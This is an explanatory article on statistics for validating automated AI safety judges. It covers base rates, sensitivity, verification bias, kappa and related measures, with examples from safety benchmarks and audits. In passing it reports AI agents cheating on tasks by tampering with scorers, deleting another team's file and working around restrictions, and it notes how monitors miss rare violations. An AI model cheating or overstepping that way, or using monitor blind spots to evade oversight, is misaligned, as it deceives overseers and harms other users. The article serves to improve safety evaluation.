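# Why agreement with human raters is weak evidence that an automated safety judge works

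## What is an automated safety judge, and how is it usually checked?

An automated safety judge is a language model or classifier that decides whether an AI system's output or behaviour breaks a safety rule. Developers and researchers rely on such judges because AI systems produce far more text than people could read. To check a judge, they usually have people label a small sample and count how often the judge gives the same verdict. High agreement is weaker evidence that the judge works than is commonly assumed, especially where the violations that matter are rare and serious.

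### Inputs, outputs and uses

Many judges are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) attributes their popularity to how flexibly researchers can specify the task. Other judges, such as Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, are classifiers trained only for safety.

The instructions can be very short. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the judge receives a question and an answer, and replies YES if the answer is harmless or NO if it is harmful. Several models judge each answer separately and the majority decides. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), Li, Hou and colleagues used much longer instructions to study whether "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer, expose harmful material in that working. Their judges receive the user's question, the text to assess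 and twenty safety principles, each with a description of the scores from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk). A judge scores the text on every principle and gives a reason of at most twenty words for each score. Li and colleagues average the scores of two judges and treat the text as a severe failure if any principle reaches 4.

On a benchmark, a judge scores every response, and the tested model's result is the share of responses the judge flags. AI companies also use judges to audit models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model probed the tested model in simulated scenarios. A separate judge model scored the sessions on several dozen dimensions, including fraud and deception of users. Anthropic has released Petri, a tool for such audits, whose judges score each conversation and pass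 the most concerning ones to human reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used an early version in its own tests of a Claude model. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with the institute's red team, the staff who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses.

Developers also use automated judges to moderate live traffic. Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable 5.1 that block certain exchanges about biology and cybersecurity. They also block some harmless exchanges, which the company accepts in order to have a wider safety margin. Its automated monitoring of internal traffic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

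A missed violation matters more in some of these uses than in others. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), in which three judge models score every transcript, treats the scores as meaningful mainly in relative terms, because the absolute values depend on which scenarios the testers included. A mediocre judge may be good enough for such comparisons, since one that misses half of every model's violations can still rank the models correctly. But a live filter that misses half the violations lets half of them through. And if people read only the transcripts a judge flags, they may never see a violation that it scored low.

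### Judge against truth

Suppose we knew whether each of 220 outputs was a violation and could compare the judge's verdicts with the truth. The figures below come from a worked example in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), with the judge in place of the medical test and a violation in place of the disease.

| | Violation | Not a violation | Total |
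|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| Judge does not flag | 7 | 168 | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of items that are violations, here 51 of 220, or 23%. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of violations that the judge flags, here 44 of 51, or 86%. Specificity is the share of non-violations that it does not flag, here 168 of 169, or 99%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 44 of 45, or 98%. Overall, the judge is right on 212 of 220 items, or 96%, but it misses about one violation in seven.

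In practice, researchers replace the table's "violation" and "not a violation" columns with "reviewer flags" and "reviewer does not flag", because their reference label is a human reviewer's verdict, not the true status of each item. The arithmetic stays the same, but the results have different meanings. The 96% becomes raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the reference label match. The 86% becomes apparent sensitivity, the sensitivity the judge would have if the human labels were correct. Because "two tests could agree and both be wrong," the FDA wants test makers to report "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity when the comparison is not an accepted reference standard.

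So a human label is a second measurement of whether a response contains a violation, alongside the judge's. If a response contains a working method for making a toxic gas, a reviewer who knows too little chemistry to notice will label it safe, even though it is a violation. The FDA does let some comparisons stand in for the truth. It defines a reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present, and an expert panel can construct one where none exists. Labels from careful reviewers might meet that definition for harmful text, but this has to be shown for the particular reviewers and harms involved, and a majority vote does not show it.

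### How researchers check their judges

Benchmark papers often describe this check in a few paragraphs of an appendix. *DailySafe* (2026) compared its judge with human verdicts on 300 randomly chosen interactions and found the same safety verdict on 269 (89.7%). *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used 225 query-response pairs and called the majority vote of three annotators the "ground truth". *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reported a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, between 0.81 and 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and concluded that its judge is an "effective and scalable alternative to human annotation". *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) was more careful. Its judge of final answers matched the human majority in 95 of 100 cases, and the paper claims agreement only "on this sample".

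The *DailySafe* figure was calculated after the disagreements had been inspected case by case. The FDA warns test makers against correcting their results by re-examining only the disagreements, a practice it calls discrepant resolution. Re-examination can settle who was right in those cases, but it misses any output that the judge and the reviewer both got wrong, because they agreed on it.

An agreement percentage also doesn't show whether the judge's errors were missed attacks or false alarms. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) tested jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to drop its safeguards, and had three annotators score 50 responses. The judge agreed with the human majority on 94% of them, matching the top of the 86–94% range for agreement between pairs of annotators. The human majority counted 39 attacks as successful (78%), and the judge counted 36 (72%). Since they disagreed on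 only three responses, all three must have been attacks that the human majority counted as successful and the judge did not. The judge's apparent sensitivity was therefore 92% (36 of 39), and its apparent specificity was 100%. Missed attacks are the errors a safety team least wants, though three cases are too few to prove that the judge is lenient.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe such a check in unusual detail in *Bloom*. Bloom is an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or flattery of a user's delusions. It generates scenarios, runs the model through them, and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. To test the judge, the developers hand-labelled 40 transcripts, chosen from across the range of scores and covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 judge models score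 them. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, in this case the ranking of the 40 transcripts by human score and their ranking by judge score. If there are no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of transcripts and d is the difference between a transcript's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and reversed orders give −1. Because only the order counts, a judge that gave every transcript half its human score would have a correlation of 1, even though it would never give a 7, the lowest score at which Bloom counts a behaviour as present.

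Gupta and colleagues write that they care less about the whole distribution than about the extremes, so they also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human labels matched most consistently at the low and high ends. The few large disagreements involved very technical transcripts or borderline behaviour, and the team saw no systematic error in them. They add that the two best judges probably did better partly because the team had refined the prompts by looking at those same models' failures. They also note that nobody knows how common the behaviours are in the models under test, which is one reason they also ran Bloom on models deliberately set up to misbehave.

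The small sample is another caveat. Forty transcripts across 12 behaviours is only three or four per behaviour, and some of those have low scores. The correlation of 0.86 is decent evidence that the judge can tell strong cases from weak ones across a mixed set, but hardly any evidence about how often it would miss blackmail in particular.

*Chain of Risk* supports its automated scoring by comparing it with human scoring. Three annotators each scored a balanced sample of 80 texts on all twenty principles, giving 1,600 scores per rater. On reasoning traces, a judge and a person gave exactly the same score 84.7% of the time, while two people did so 80.9% of the time. On final answers, the figures were 86.7% and 84.3%. Correlations and kappa on the unsafe label showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that the scoring pipeline is "a reliable proxy for human safety judgments".

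The numbers support that claim if it is read literally, as a claim about human judgments. But the study then uses the scores to count unsafe outputs, and matching humans is a low standard for that purpose. When two annotators score the same text differently, at least one of them is wrong, and this happened in almost a fifth of the comparisons on reasoning traces. A judge could agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be wrong as often as they are. The 1,600 scores also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 80 texts. Presumably everybody gives a text about poisoning a 1 for intellectual property, and such easy matches push the agreement up.

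The balanced sample differs sharply from the full set of outputs that the judges scored. Li and colleagues ran 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each. Depending on the model, severely unsafe reasoning led to an acceptable answer in 0.02% to 3.05% of cases, and acceptable reasoning led to a severely unsafe answer in 0.03% to 1.69%. Balancing the sample across types of failure was sensible, because a random draw of 80 might have contained no severe failures. However, the types are defined by the judges' own scores. An output that the judges wrongly scored as harmless is grouped with the many outputs that really were safe, and a balanced sample of 80 can include only a handful from that group. The annotators therefore had little chance of seeing the violations that the judges had missed.

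### From matching reviewers to catching violations

People usually infer that a judge works because it and human reviewers gave the same verdict on nearly every output in a sample. They reason that the reviewers were right, so the judge was right too, about violations as well as harmless outputs. They then conclude that the judge will catch violations in use, because the outputs it sees there will be similar to those in the sample. This argument depends on four assumptions.

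The sample must contain enough violations to estimate sensitivity, because harmless outputs don't help with that estimate, however many the reviewers label. In the FDA's example, the test caught 44 of 51 true cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still ran from 74.3% to 93.2%. Many safety checks include fewer than 51 violations, and there may be only two or three for each type of harm.

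Comparing a judge with human reviewers works only if the reviewers are accurate. If a reviewer misses a violation, a judge that also misses it is scored as correct, while a judge that catches it is scored as raising a false alarm. A judge that is better than its reviewers will therefore look worse than it is. FDA guidance makes the same point about new medical tests, noting that poor agreement may mean a bad test or a bad comparison and that statistics alone are not enough to determine which.

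The judge's errors also have to be independent of the reviewers'. When two raters make mistakes on different outputs, they disagree, which gives someone a reason to recheck those outputs. Mistakes they share are counted as agreement and raise the agreement figure.

Finally, the sample has to resemble the cases that the judge will score in use. The FDA describes how a test can look better than it is when a study includes only very healthy and very sick patients and leaves out the difficult cases in between. The types of harm in a sample can similarly distort the results for a safety judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that language models are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence, and generally poor at spotting safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance. A bank would therefore learn very little from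 good agreement on a sample full of violent requests. A sample that resembles real use may also contain too few violations to test the judge. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) deliberately included extra unsafe outcomes in the 185 responses that its annotator labelled. Its kappa of 0.86 therefore applies to a sample with a higher share of unsafe outcomes than the full set of responses that the judge scored.

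## What does an agreement figure say when violations are rare?

An agreement figure combines how often the judge is right about violations with how often it is right about harmless outputs. When violations are rare, nearly all of the figure comes from the harmless outputs. A judge can then agree with its reviewers on almost every output and still miss most violations, or raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

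### The agreement formula

Write p for prevalence. The judge and the reference label agree in two situations. Either the item is a violation and the judge flags it, which accounts for a share p × sensitivity of all items, or the item is harmless and the judge leaves it alone, which accounts for (1 − p) × specificity. Adding them gives

raw agreement = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity.

Raw agreement is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence. At 50% prevalence, the two rates count equally. At 1%, specificity has 99 times the weight of sensitivity, so a judge that goes from catching every violation to catching none loses one percentage point of agreement.

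Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) give all the counts needed to try this out in *SARSteer*. They developed a method for getting models that take spoken input to refuse harmful requests, and used a language model to judge whether each response was unsafe. To check the judge, annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing its verdicts or which model had produced each one.

| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Total |
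|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 183 | 43 | 226 |
| Judge: safe | 3 | 271 | 274 |
| Total | 186 | 314 | 500 |

If the human labels are correct, 186 of the 500 responses (37.2%) are violations. The judge flagged 183 of them, a sensitivity of 98.4%, and left 271 of the 314 safe responses unflagged, a specificity of 86.3%. It agreed with the annotators on 454 of the 500 responses (90.8%), and 81% of its flags were right.

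Few deployed systems produce violations 37% of the time. In the next table, the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same while the prevalence falls. The last column is for a judge that never flags anything.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Precision | Agreement if nothing is ever flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.2% | 90.8% | 81% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 44% | 90% |
| 1% | 86.4% | 7% | 99% |
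| 0.1% | 86.3% | 0.7% | 99.9% |

At the 1% rate in the table, 10,000 outputs would include 100 violations, and the judge would flag about 98 of them. It would also flag about 1,356 of the 9,900 harmless outputs, so only about 7% of its 1,454 flags would be correct. Agreement is only four points lower than in the original sample, but precision has fallen much further. A useless judge that never flags anything would agree with the human raters more often than the real one, by more than twelve points.

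This argument is much older than language models. The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen made it about psychological tests in 1955, in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores*. They showed that when a condition is rare enough, a test that separates patients from healthy people fairly well can still make more mistakes than a clinician who assumes that nobody has the condition. Their rule for when a positive result is more likely right than wrong is

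p / (1 − p) > (1 − specificity) / sensitivity.

The same inequality determines whether a judge agrees with its reviewers more often than a judge that never flags anything. For the SARSteer judge, the right-hand side is 0.137 / 0.984, or 0.139, so the threshold is a prevalence of about 12%. Below that, most of its flags are false alarms, and a judge that never flags anything would have a higher agreement score.

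A judge with low precision can still be useful for screening. At 1% prevalence, the SARSteer judge would narrow 10,000 outputs to 1,454 and keep nearly all the violations, which is useful to a team with time to read 1,454 outputs. As an automatic block, it would be hard to tolerate because it would suppress about 14 harmless answers for every violation it stopped. On a benchmark, it would produce a violation rate of 14.5% when the true rate was 1%, unless someone corrected for the judge's errors.

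### One judge, many prevalences

A judge's precision varies between the models it scores because the prevalence of violations varies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries, as when an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using.

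The tracker's overview gives these rates but no error rates for the verdicts behind them. The method used to reach those verdicts must have a far lower false-positive rate than the SARSteer judge, which would have flagged about 14% of honest runs and so could never have returned a score of 0.8%. Suppose a much stricter judge catches 95% of cheating and wrongly flags only 0.5% of honest runs, and that the published rates are the true ones. In 1,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, the judge would raise about eight correct flags and five false ones, a precision of 61%. In 1,000 runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash, it would raise about 597 correct flags and two false ones, a precision of 99.7%. The pooled precision is 98.9% because nearly all the flags come from Gemini, so it greatly overstates the reliability of a flag against Astra.

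Prevalence can also differ for the same models in different surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed AI agents in networks of 256, where they could see some of one another's work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The same hypothetical judge would have a precision of about 99% on the first group and 80% on the second.

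All of these calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity are fixed, but both may change. In each of the 43 false alarms in SARSteer, the model refused the request and then explained the danger, offered advice on prevention or suggested a legitimate alternative, and the judge flagged the response because of its topic. The judge's specificity therefore depends on how often the tested models answer in this way. Such answers are uncommon in ordinary traffic, where most people ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets, so specificity there would probably be well above 86% and precision at 1% prevalence well above 7%. A new model that explains its refusals at length would lower both.

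Sensitivity can shift for similar reasons. Some of the SARSteer responses came from two well-known jailbreak methods, and a judge that recognises violations produced this way may do worse on those that nobody deliberately provoked. Developers also train models against the failures they can detect, so the remaining violations may be unusually hard to detect.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a change of setting caused such a shift. Its "scanners" are language models that read transcripts of AI agents at work and flag defects in the benchmark, such as the agent being able to see the answer. None of the benchmarks used to develop the scanners involved a conversation with a user. On a customer-service benchmark, the scanner based on GPT-5.4 mistook ordinary remarks by the customer for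 leaked answers. It gave one transcript the highest severity score because the customer mentioned which order contained a tablet computer. A scanner based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same instructions, correctly gave that transcript a zero.

### How many violations a check needs

Sensitivity can be estimated only from the violations, and at 1% prevalence a random sample of 500 outputs contains just five violations on average. About one in eight such samples contains two or fewer.

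If the judge catches all five violations, its observed sensitivity is 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval extends down to 48%. A judge with a true sensitivity of 48% would still catch five violations in a row about one time in forty (0.478⁵ = 0.025), which is the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval. So a judge that catches all five in this sample could still miss half of all violations.

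The agreement figure from the same sample looks much more reliable. If the judge and the reviewers match on 495 of the 500 outputs, the 95% interval for agreement runs from 97.7% to 99.7%. The interval is the same whether the judge wrongly flagged five harmless outputs or missed all five violations in the sample.

To show with 95% confidence that a judge's sensitivity is above 95%, it must catch at least 59 violations without a miss. A judge with a sensitivity of exactly 95% would catch 59 in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. (The interval above uses a stricter 2.5% threshold, which would require 72.) At 1% prevalence, finding 59 violations means labelling about 5,900 random outputs. If the judge misses one violation, the requirement rises to 93 violations, or about 9,300 outputs. Anthropic's monitoring found workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of completions. For behaviour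 that rare, finding 59 violations would mean labelling more than 590,000 outputs, even if the judge missed none.

By this standard the SARSteer check did well on sensitivity. The judge missed three of 186 violations, which gives an exact interval of about 95% to 99.7%. The check had that many violations only because more than a third of the responses were unsafe, and this high prevalence also made its agreement and precision a poor guide to a system in ordinary use.

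Sensitivity also matters when a judge finds nothing. Mohl and colleagues worked out how many transcripts someone has to check before a clean result rules out a violation rate above 5%. About 75 transcripts are enough with reviewers who catch 80% of violations, but it takes about 120 with a scanner that catches half. A team that doesn't know its judge's sensitivity can't tell what violation rate a clean result rules out.

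### Enriched samples

The obvious remedy is to put extra violations into the sample. What this does to the results depends on how the researchers choose them.

If evaluators choose violations without reference to the judge's verdict, for example by adding outputs that experts have already confirmed as harmful, the sample gives a fair estimate of the judge's sensitivity to violations of that kind. Precision and raw agreement will be wrong for real use, because violations are more common in the sample than in real use. If evaluators instead select outputs that the judge has flagged, the sample gives a fair estimate of precision but overstates sensitivity, because it over-represents the violations that the judge caught.

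In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, the judge flags 50. Reviewers read all 50 and find 30 violations. They also read 50 of the 950 unflagged outputs and find two. Among the reviewed outputs, the judge caught 30 of 32 violations, or 94%. But each reviewed unflagged output represents 19 in the full set, so the two misses represent about 38. The better estimate of sensitivity is therefore 30 out of 68, or 44%. Statisticians call this correction inverse-probability weighting. Each reviewed item gets a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number reviewed from that group, which here is 1 for flagged outputs and 19 for unflagged ones.

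Mohl and colleagues used this design. They calculated that about 100 confirmed cases of a defect would let them estimate a scanner's sensitivity to within 8.5 percentage points if its true value was 85%. At 10% prevalence, finding that many by random sampling would have meant reading about 1,000 transcripts for each type of defect. They aimed instead for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and their reviewers read 742. Even so, they confirmed only 62 cases in which the agent could see the answer, 20 of ambiguous answer formats, 19 of tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, and 10 of broken tools. The resulting estimates are imprecise. For broken tools, the GPT-5.4 scanner's estimated sensitivity was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

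Weighting changed some results drastically. The GPT-5.4 scanner flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed cases of ambiguous answer formats, an unweighted sensitivity of 70%. Weighting lowered the estimate to 25%, because the six cases it missed represented about three times as many transcripts as the 14 it caught.

The weighted results also show how misleading agreement can be as a way of choosing between judges. Mohl and colleagues tested each scanner alone and in two combinations, one that averaged the two scores and rounded down, and one that took the higher score. These are the figures for transcripts in which the agent could see the answer, with agreement measured against the human labels:

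| Scanner | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both, rounded down | 88% | 39% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 42% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 70% | 84% |
| Higher score of the two | 79% | 75% | 80% |

Ranking the scanners by agreement reverses their ranking by sensitivity, so a team that picked the scanner with the highest agreement would get the one that misses the most cases. The figures imply that this defect affected roughly 15% of transcripts, so it wasn't even very rare. For broken tools, which were less common, the rounded-down average again had the highest agreement, 92%, but caught only 10% of cases. The reviewers could see the scanners' output while they labelled, which may have drawn their labels towards it, so the true sensitivities could be even lower.

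When reviewers read only what the judge flags, no weighting can correct the estimate of its sensitivity, because every violation they confirm is one the judge caught, so apparent sensitivity is always 100%. Medical statisticians call the general problem verification bias, which occurs when the test result determines who gets the definitive examination. NIST, the US standards institute, came close to this situation in an audit of cheating. Its staff confirmed each reported case of successful cheating by hand, which protects the report against false accusations, but they warned that their tool could have missed cases.

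The UK AI Security Institute revised its monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms. It then estimated how many cases the monitor missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, so the estimate did not depend on what the monitor had flagged. The estimate still applies only to the kind of cheating that people manage to find, and the institute treats its published rates as lower bounds.

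*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) is an example of a thorough design for studying a very rare event. It estimated how many Texas crashes involved someone whose pregnancy the police had noted in their written account. A keyword search of 5,018,079 accounts picked out 6,840, and a model confirmed 5,333 of those. To find out what the search had missed, the researchers had the same model read 499,306 accounts drawn at random from the rest. People who could not see the model's answers then checked a sample that covered its whole range of confidence. Weighted sensitivity was 99.9%, and the corrected total was 5,467 crashes, or about one in 900.

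A safety team could copy the sampling plan but should not expect the same result. A reader can usually tell at a glance whether an account mentions a pregnancy. Deciding whether an answer gives real help to a poisoner is harder, both for the model and for the people who check it.

### Misses as a share of what?

Even a well-designed check can mislead if it divides the judge's errors by the wrong total. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested three models with harmful requests in English and Hausa, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the 1,440 responses. Two experts labelled 270 of them, and the judge matched the human labels on 234, or 86.7%. Said and Sani report a precision of 94.4%, a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. They describe the false negative rate as "Judge misses 1 in 10 violations".

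A false negative rate is normally the share of violations that the judge misses, or one minus sensitivity. But Said and Sani report 26 misses, so their 9.6% rate is a share of all 270 responses, including the safe ones. Their 3.7% false positive rate is also a share of all 270, since that gives 10 false positives, which with the 26 misses make up the 36 disagreements.

Readers can work out the right totals from the published precision. If 10 false alarms left 94.4% of flags correct, there were about 169 correct flags. Adding the 26 misses gives about 195 violations, so the judge missed 13% of them. That leaves about 75 safe responses, of which the judge flagged 10, also 13%. Rounding in the published precision allows for 193 to 196 violations, which barely changes either rate. The judge wrongly flagged safe responses more than three times as often as the published rate suggests, although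 Said and Sani conclude that it is rarely too strict.

In the reconstructed table, sensitivity and specificity are both 86.7%, so the agreement formula gives 86.7% raw agreement at any prevalence. At 1% prevalence, precision would fall from 94% to 6% while raw agreement stayed the same.

Dividing misses by all items is most misleading when violations are rare, because the result can never exceed the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, a judge that missed every violation would have a "false negative rate" of only 1%. Lin and colleagues use this denominator when they report their judge's false negative rate as only 3 in 500, or 0.6%. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses, or 1.6%, which is still very good but nearly three times as high.

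Reported violation rates can vary for the same reason. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt a set of hacking exercises and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. On average the models passed 41.5% of attempts, and 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all attempts. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with earlier estimates of 0.3% of logs, from NIST, and 3.4% of successful runs, from another study. Those audits covered other models and used other methods, so the denominator explains only part of the gap. But working out a judge's precision requires the prevalence among the items the judge will score, which could be all runs or only the successful ones.

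### Unequal errors

Raw agreement also treats every mistake as equally bad. If a judge flags a harmless recipe and misses instructions for a nerve agent, that is two disagreements, each with the same weight. A safety team would usually prefer to count costs:

expected cost per item = p × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm.

If a miss and a false alarm each have a weight of 1, this is the disagreement rate. Anyone who chooses a judge by raw agreement is therefore assuming that the two errors do the same harm.

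Whether the SARSteer judge is better than no judge depends heavily on that assumption. In 10,000 outputs at 1% prevalence, having no judge means missing all 100 violations. The judge misses only two but raises about 1,356 false alarms, or about 14 for each violation it catches. It is therefore worth using if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Almost anyone would accept that ratio for instructions that could help someone kill many people, but few would accept it for mild profanity, because false alarms block legitimate answers, use up reviewers' time and may lead reviewers to dismiss flags.

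Violations also vary greatly in severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. A language model classified the harm as negligible in 40.7% of them and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are presumably more likely to report serious harm than minor harm, so the true share of severe cases could be lower.

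Even with that share, severe cases barely affect an agreement figure. Suppose 1% of outputs are violations and 3.4% of those are severe. A judge that caught every lesser violation, missed every severe one and never raised a false alarm would have a sensitivity of 96.6% and would agree with perfect reviewers on 99.97% of outputs. To show from random samples that a judge catches more than 95% of severe violations, a team would have to label about 175,000 outputs, and the judge would have to catch all 59 or so severe cases among them.

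## Do kappa and other chance-corrected statistics solve the problem?

They solve part of it. Cohen's kappa is zero for a judge that never flags anything, even when that judge's raw agreement is 99%. But kappa depends heavily on prevalence, so the same judge can look excellent in one sample and almost worthless in another. It also combines misses and false alarms in one number. Statisticians have proposed alternatives that vary less with prevalence, but two of the best known give the judge that never flags anything a nearly perfect score.

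### Calculating kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 as a way to discount the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is what we would expect if both raters used each label as often as they actually did, but assigned the labels to items at random. If the judge flags a share j of the items and the reviewer flags a share h, then

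chance agreement = j × h + (1 − j) × (1 − h),

where j × h is the probability that both flag an item and (1 − j) × (1 − h) is the probability that neither does.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In the SARSteer check of 500 responses, the judge flagged 226 (45.2%) and the annotators flagged 186 (37.2%). The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.452 × 0.372 + 0.548 × 0.628 = 0.512. Raw agreement was 0.908, so κ = (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.81.

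A judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0 at any prevalence, because its raw agreement and chance agreement both equal 1 − h, the share of outputs the reviewers didn't flag. Kappa can also distinguish between some judges with the same raw agreement. Suppose reviewers find five violations in 500 outputs. A judge that catches all five but raises five false alarms matches the reviewers on 495 outputs, as does a judge that flags nothing, but the first has a kappa of 0.66 and the second has a kappa of 0.

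### The same judge at a lower prevalence

If prevalence fell to 1% and the SARSteer judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the judge would flag 14.5% of outputs and perfect reviewers would flag 1%, so chance agreement would rise to 84.7%. Raw agreement would be only slightly higher, at 86.4%, so kappa would fall to 0.11.

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this pattern of high agreement and low kappa a paradox in 1990. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an extreme example. Two raters look for a trait in 125 people. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, but kappa is −0.02. Gwet finds this counterintuitive, because raters who agree so often should count as reliable.

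For a safety judge, though, the low value makes sense. If the people without the trait are treated as violations, one rater found two violations, the other found five, and they agreed on none of them. That should worry anyone who wants to use these raters to find violations, and the 94.4% figure doesn't reflect it.

The paradox makes verbal scales for kappa hard to defend. The best-known scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide. On their scale, the SARSteer judge's kappa is "almost perfect" in the study's sample and "slight" at 1% prevalence. Labels also vary between scales, so a kappa of 0.7 is "substantial" for Landis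 and Koch but "good" on Altman's version, which *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prefers partly because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true.

### PABAK, AC1 and alpha

The main alternatives keep the form of Cohen's formula but change the chance term.

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993, sets chance agreement at 0.5 for any label with two categories, so the formula reduces to 2 × raw agreement − 1. Because this only rescales raw agreement, PABAK always ranks judges in the same order as raw agreement does.

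Gwet's AC1 starts from a model of guessing. Raters know the right label for some items and guess the rest, and a guess is equally likely to be either label. When at least one rater guesses, they agree half the time. Gwet estimates how often guessing happens from how evenly the labels are split. If q is the average of the two raters' flag rates, the estimate is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly every label is the same. Multiplying by one half gives

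chance agreement for AC1 = 2q(1 − q).

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement. For two raters and a two-way label, expected disagreement is 2q(1 − q), apart from a small correction for sample size. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that AC1 uses this same quantity as expected *agreement*. Alpha is usually close to kappa, but it also works with more than two raters, missing labels and graded scores, which makes it convenient when several people review each output.

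The table shows all four statistics for the SARSteer judge, assuming perfect reviewers and fixed error rates. The last row is for a judge that never flags anything.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.2% | 90.8% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 87.5% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 86.4% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 86.3% | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
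| 1%, nothing flagged | 99% | 0 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

PABAK and AC1 vary much less with prevalence than kappa does, but at 1% prevalence both are higher for the judge that catches no violations than for the one that catches 98% of them. AC1 rises slightly as violations become rarer, even though precision falls sharply.

The problem with AC1 is that it assumes raters guess as if tossing a coin, which is rarely true of guesses about safety. Coin tosses would produce an even split, so Gwet treats lopsided labels as a sign that the raters knew what they were doing. But a tired reviewer who clicks "safe" on everything also produces lopsided labels, and so does a model that answers "safe" whenever it is unsure.

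### Is it a defect that kappa depends on prevalence?

Critics of kappa can object that it changes with prevalence even when the raters' skill does not. Suppose two raters each have a sensitivity and specificity of 95% and make their errors independently. They agree on 90.5% of items at any prevalence, but by Gwet's formula their kappa is 0.81 when half the items are violations and 0.14 when 1% are. If kappa is supposed to describe the raters, this is a serious defect, because two studies of equally good raters can produce very different values.

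In small samples with few violations, one or two items can also change kappa a lot. Konstantinidis and colleagues, cited by Menzner and Leidner, found in simulations that AC1 often varied less from sample to sample, and they recommend it for that reason when samples are small and labels are lopsided.

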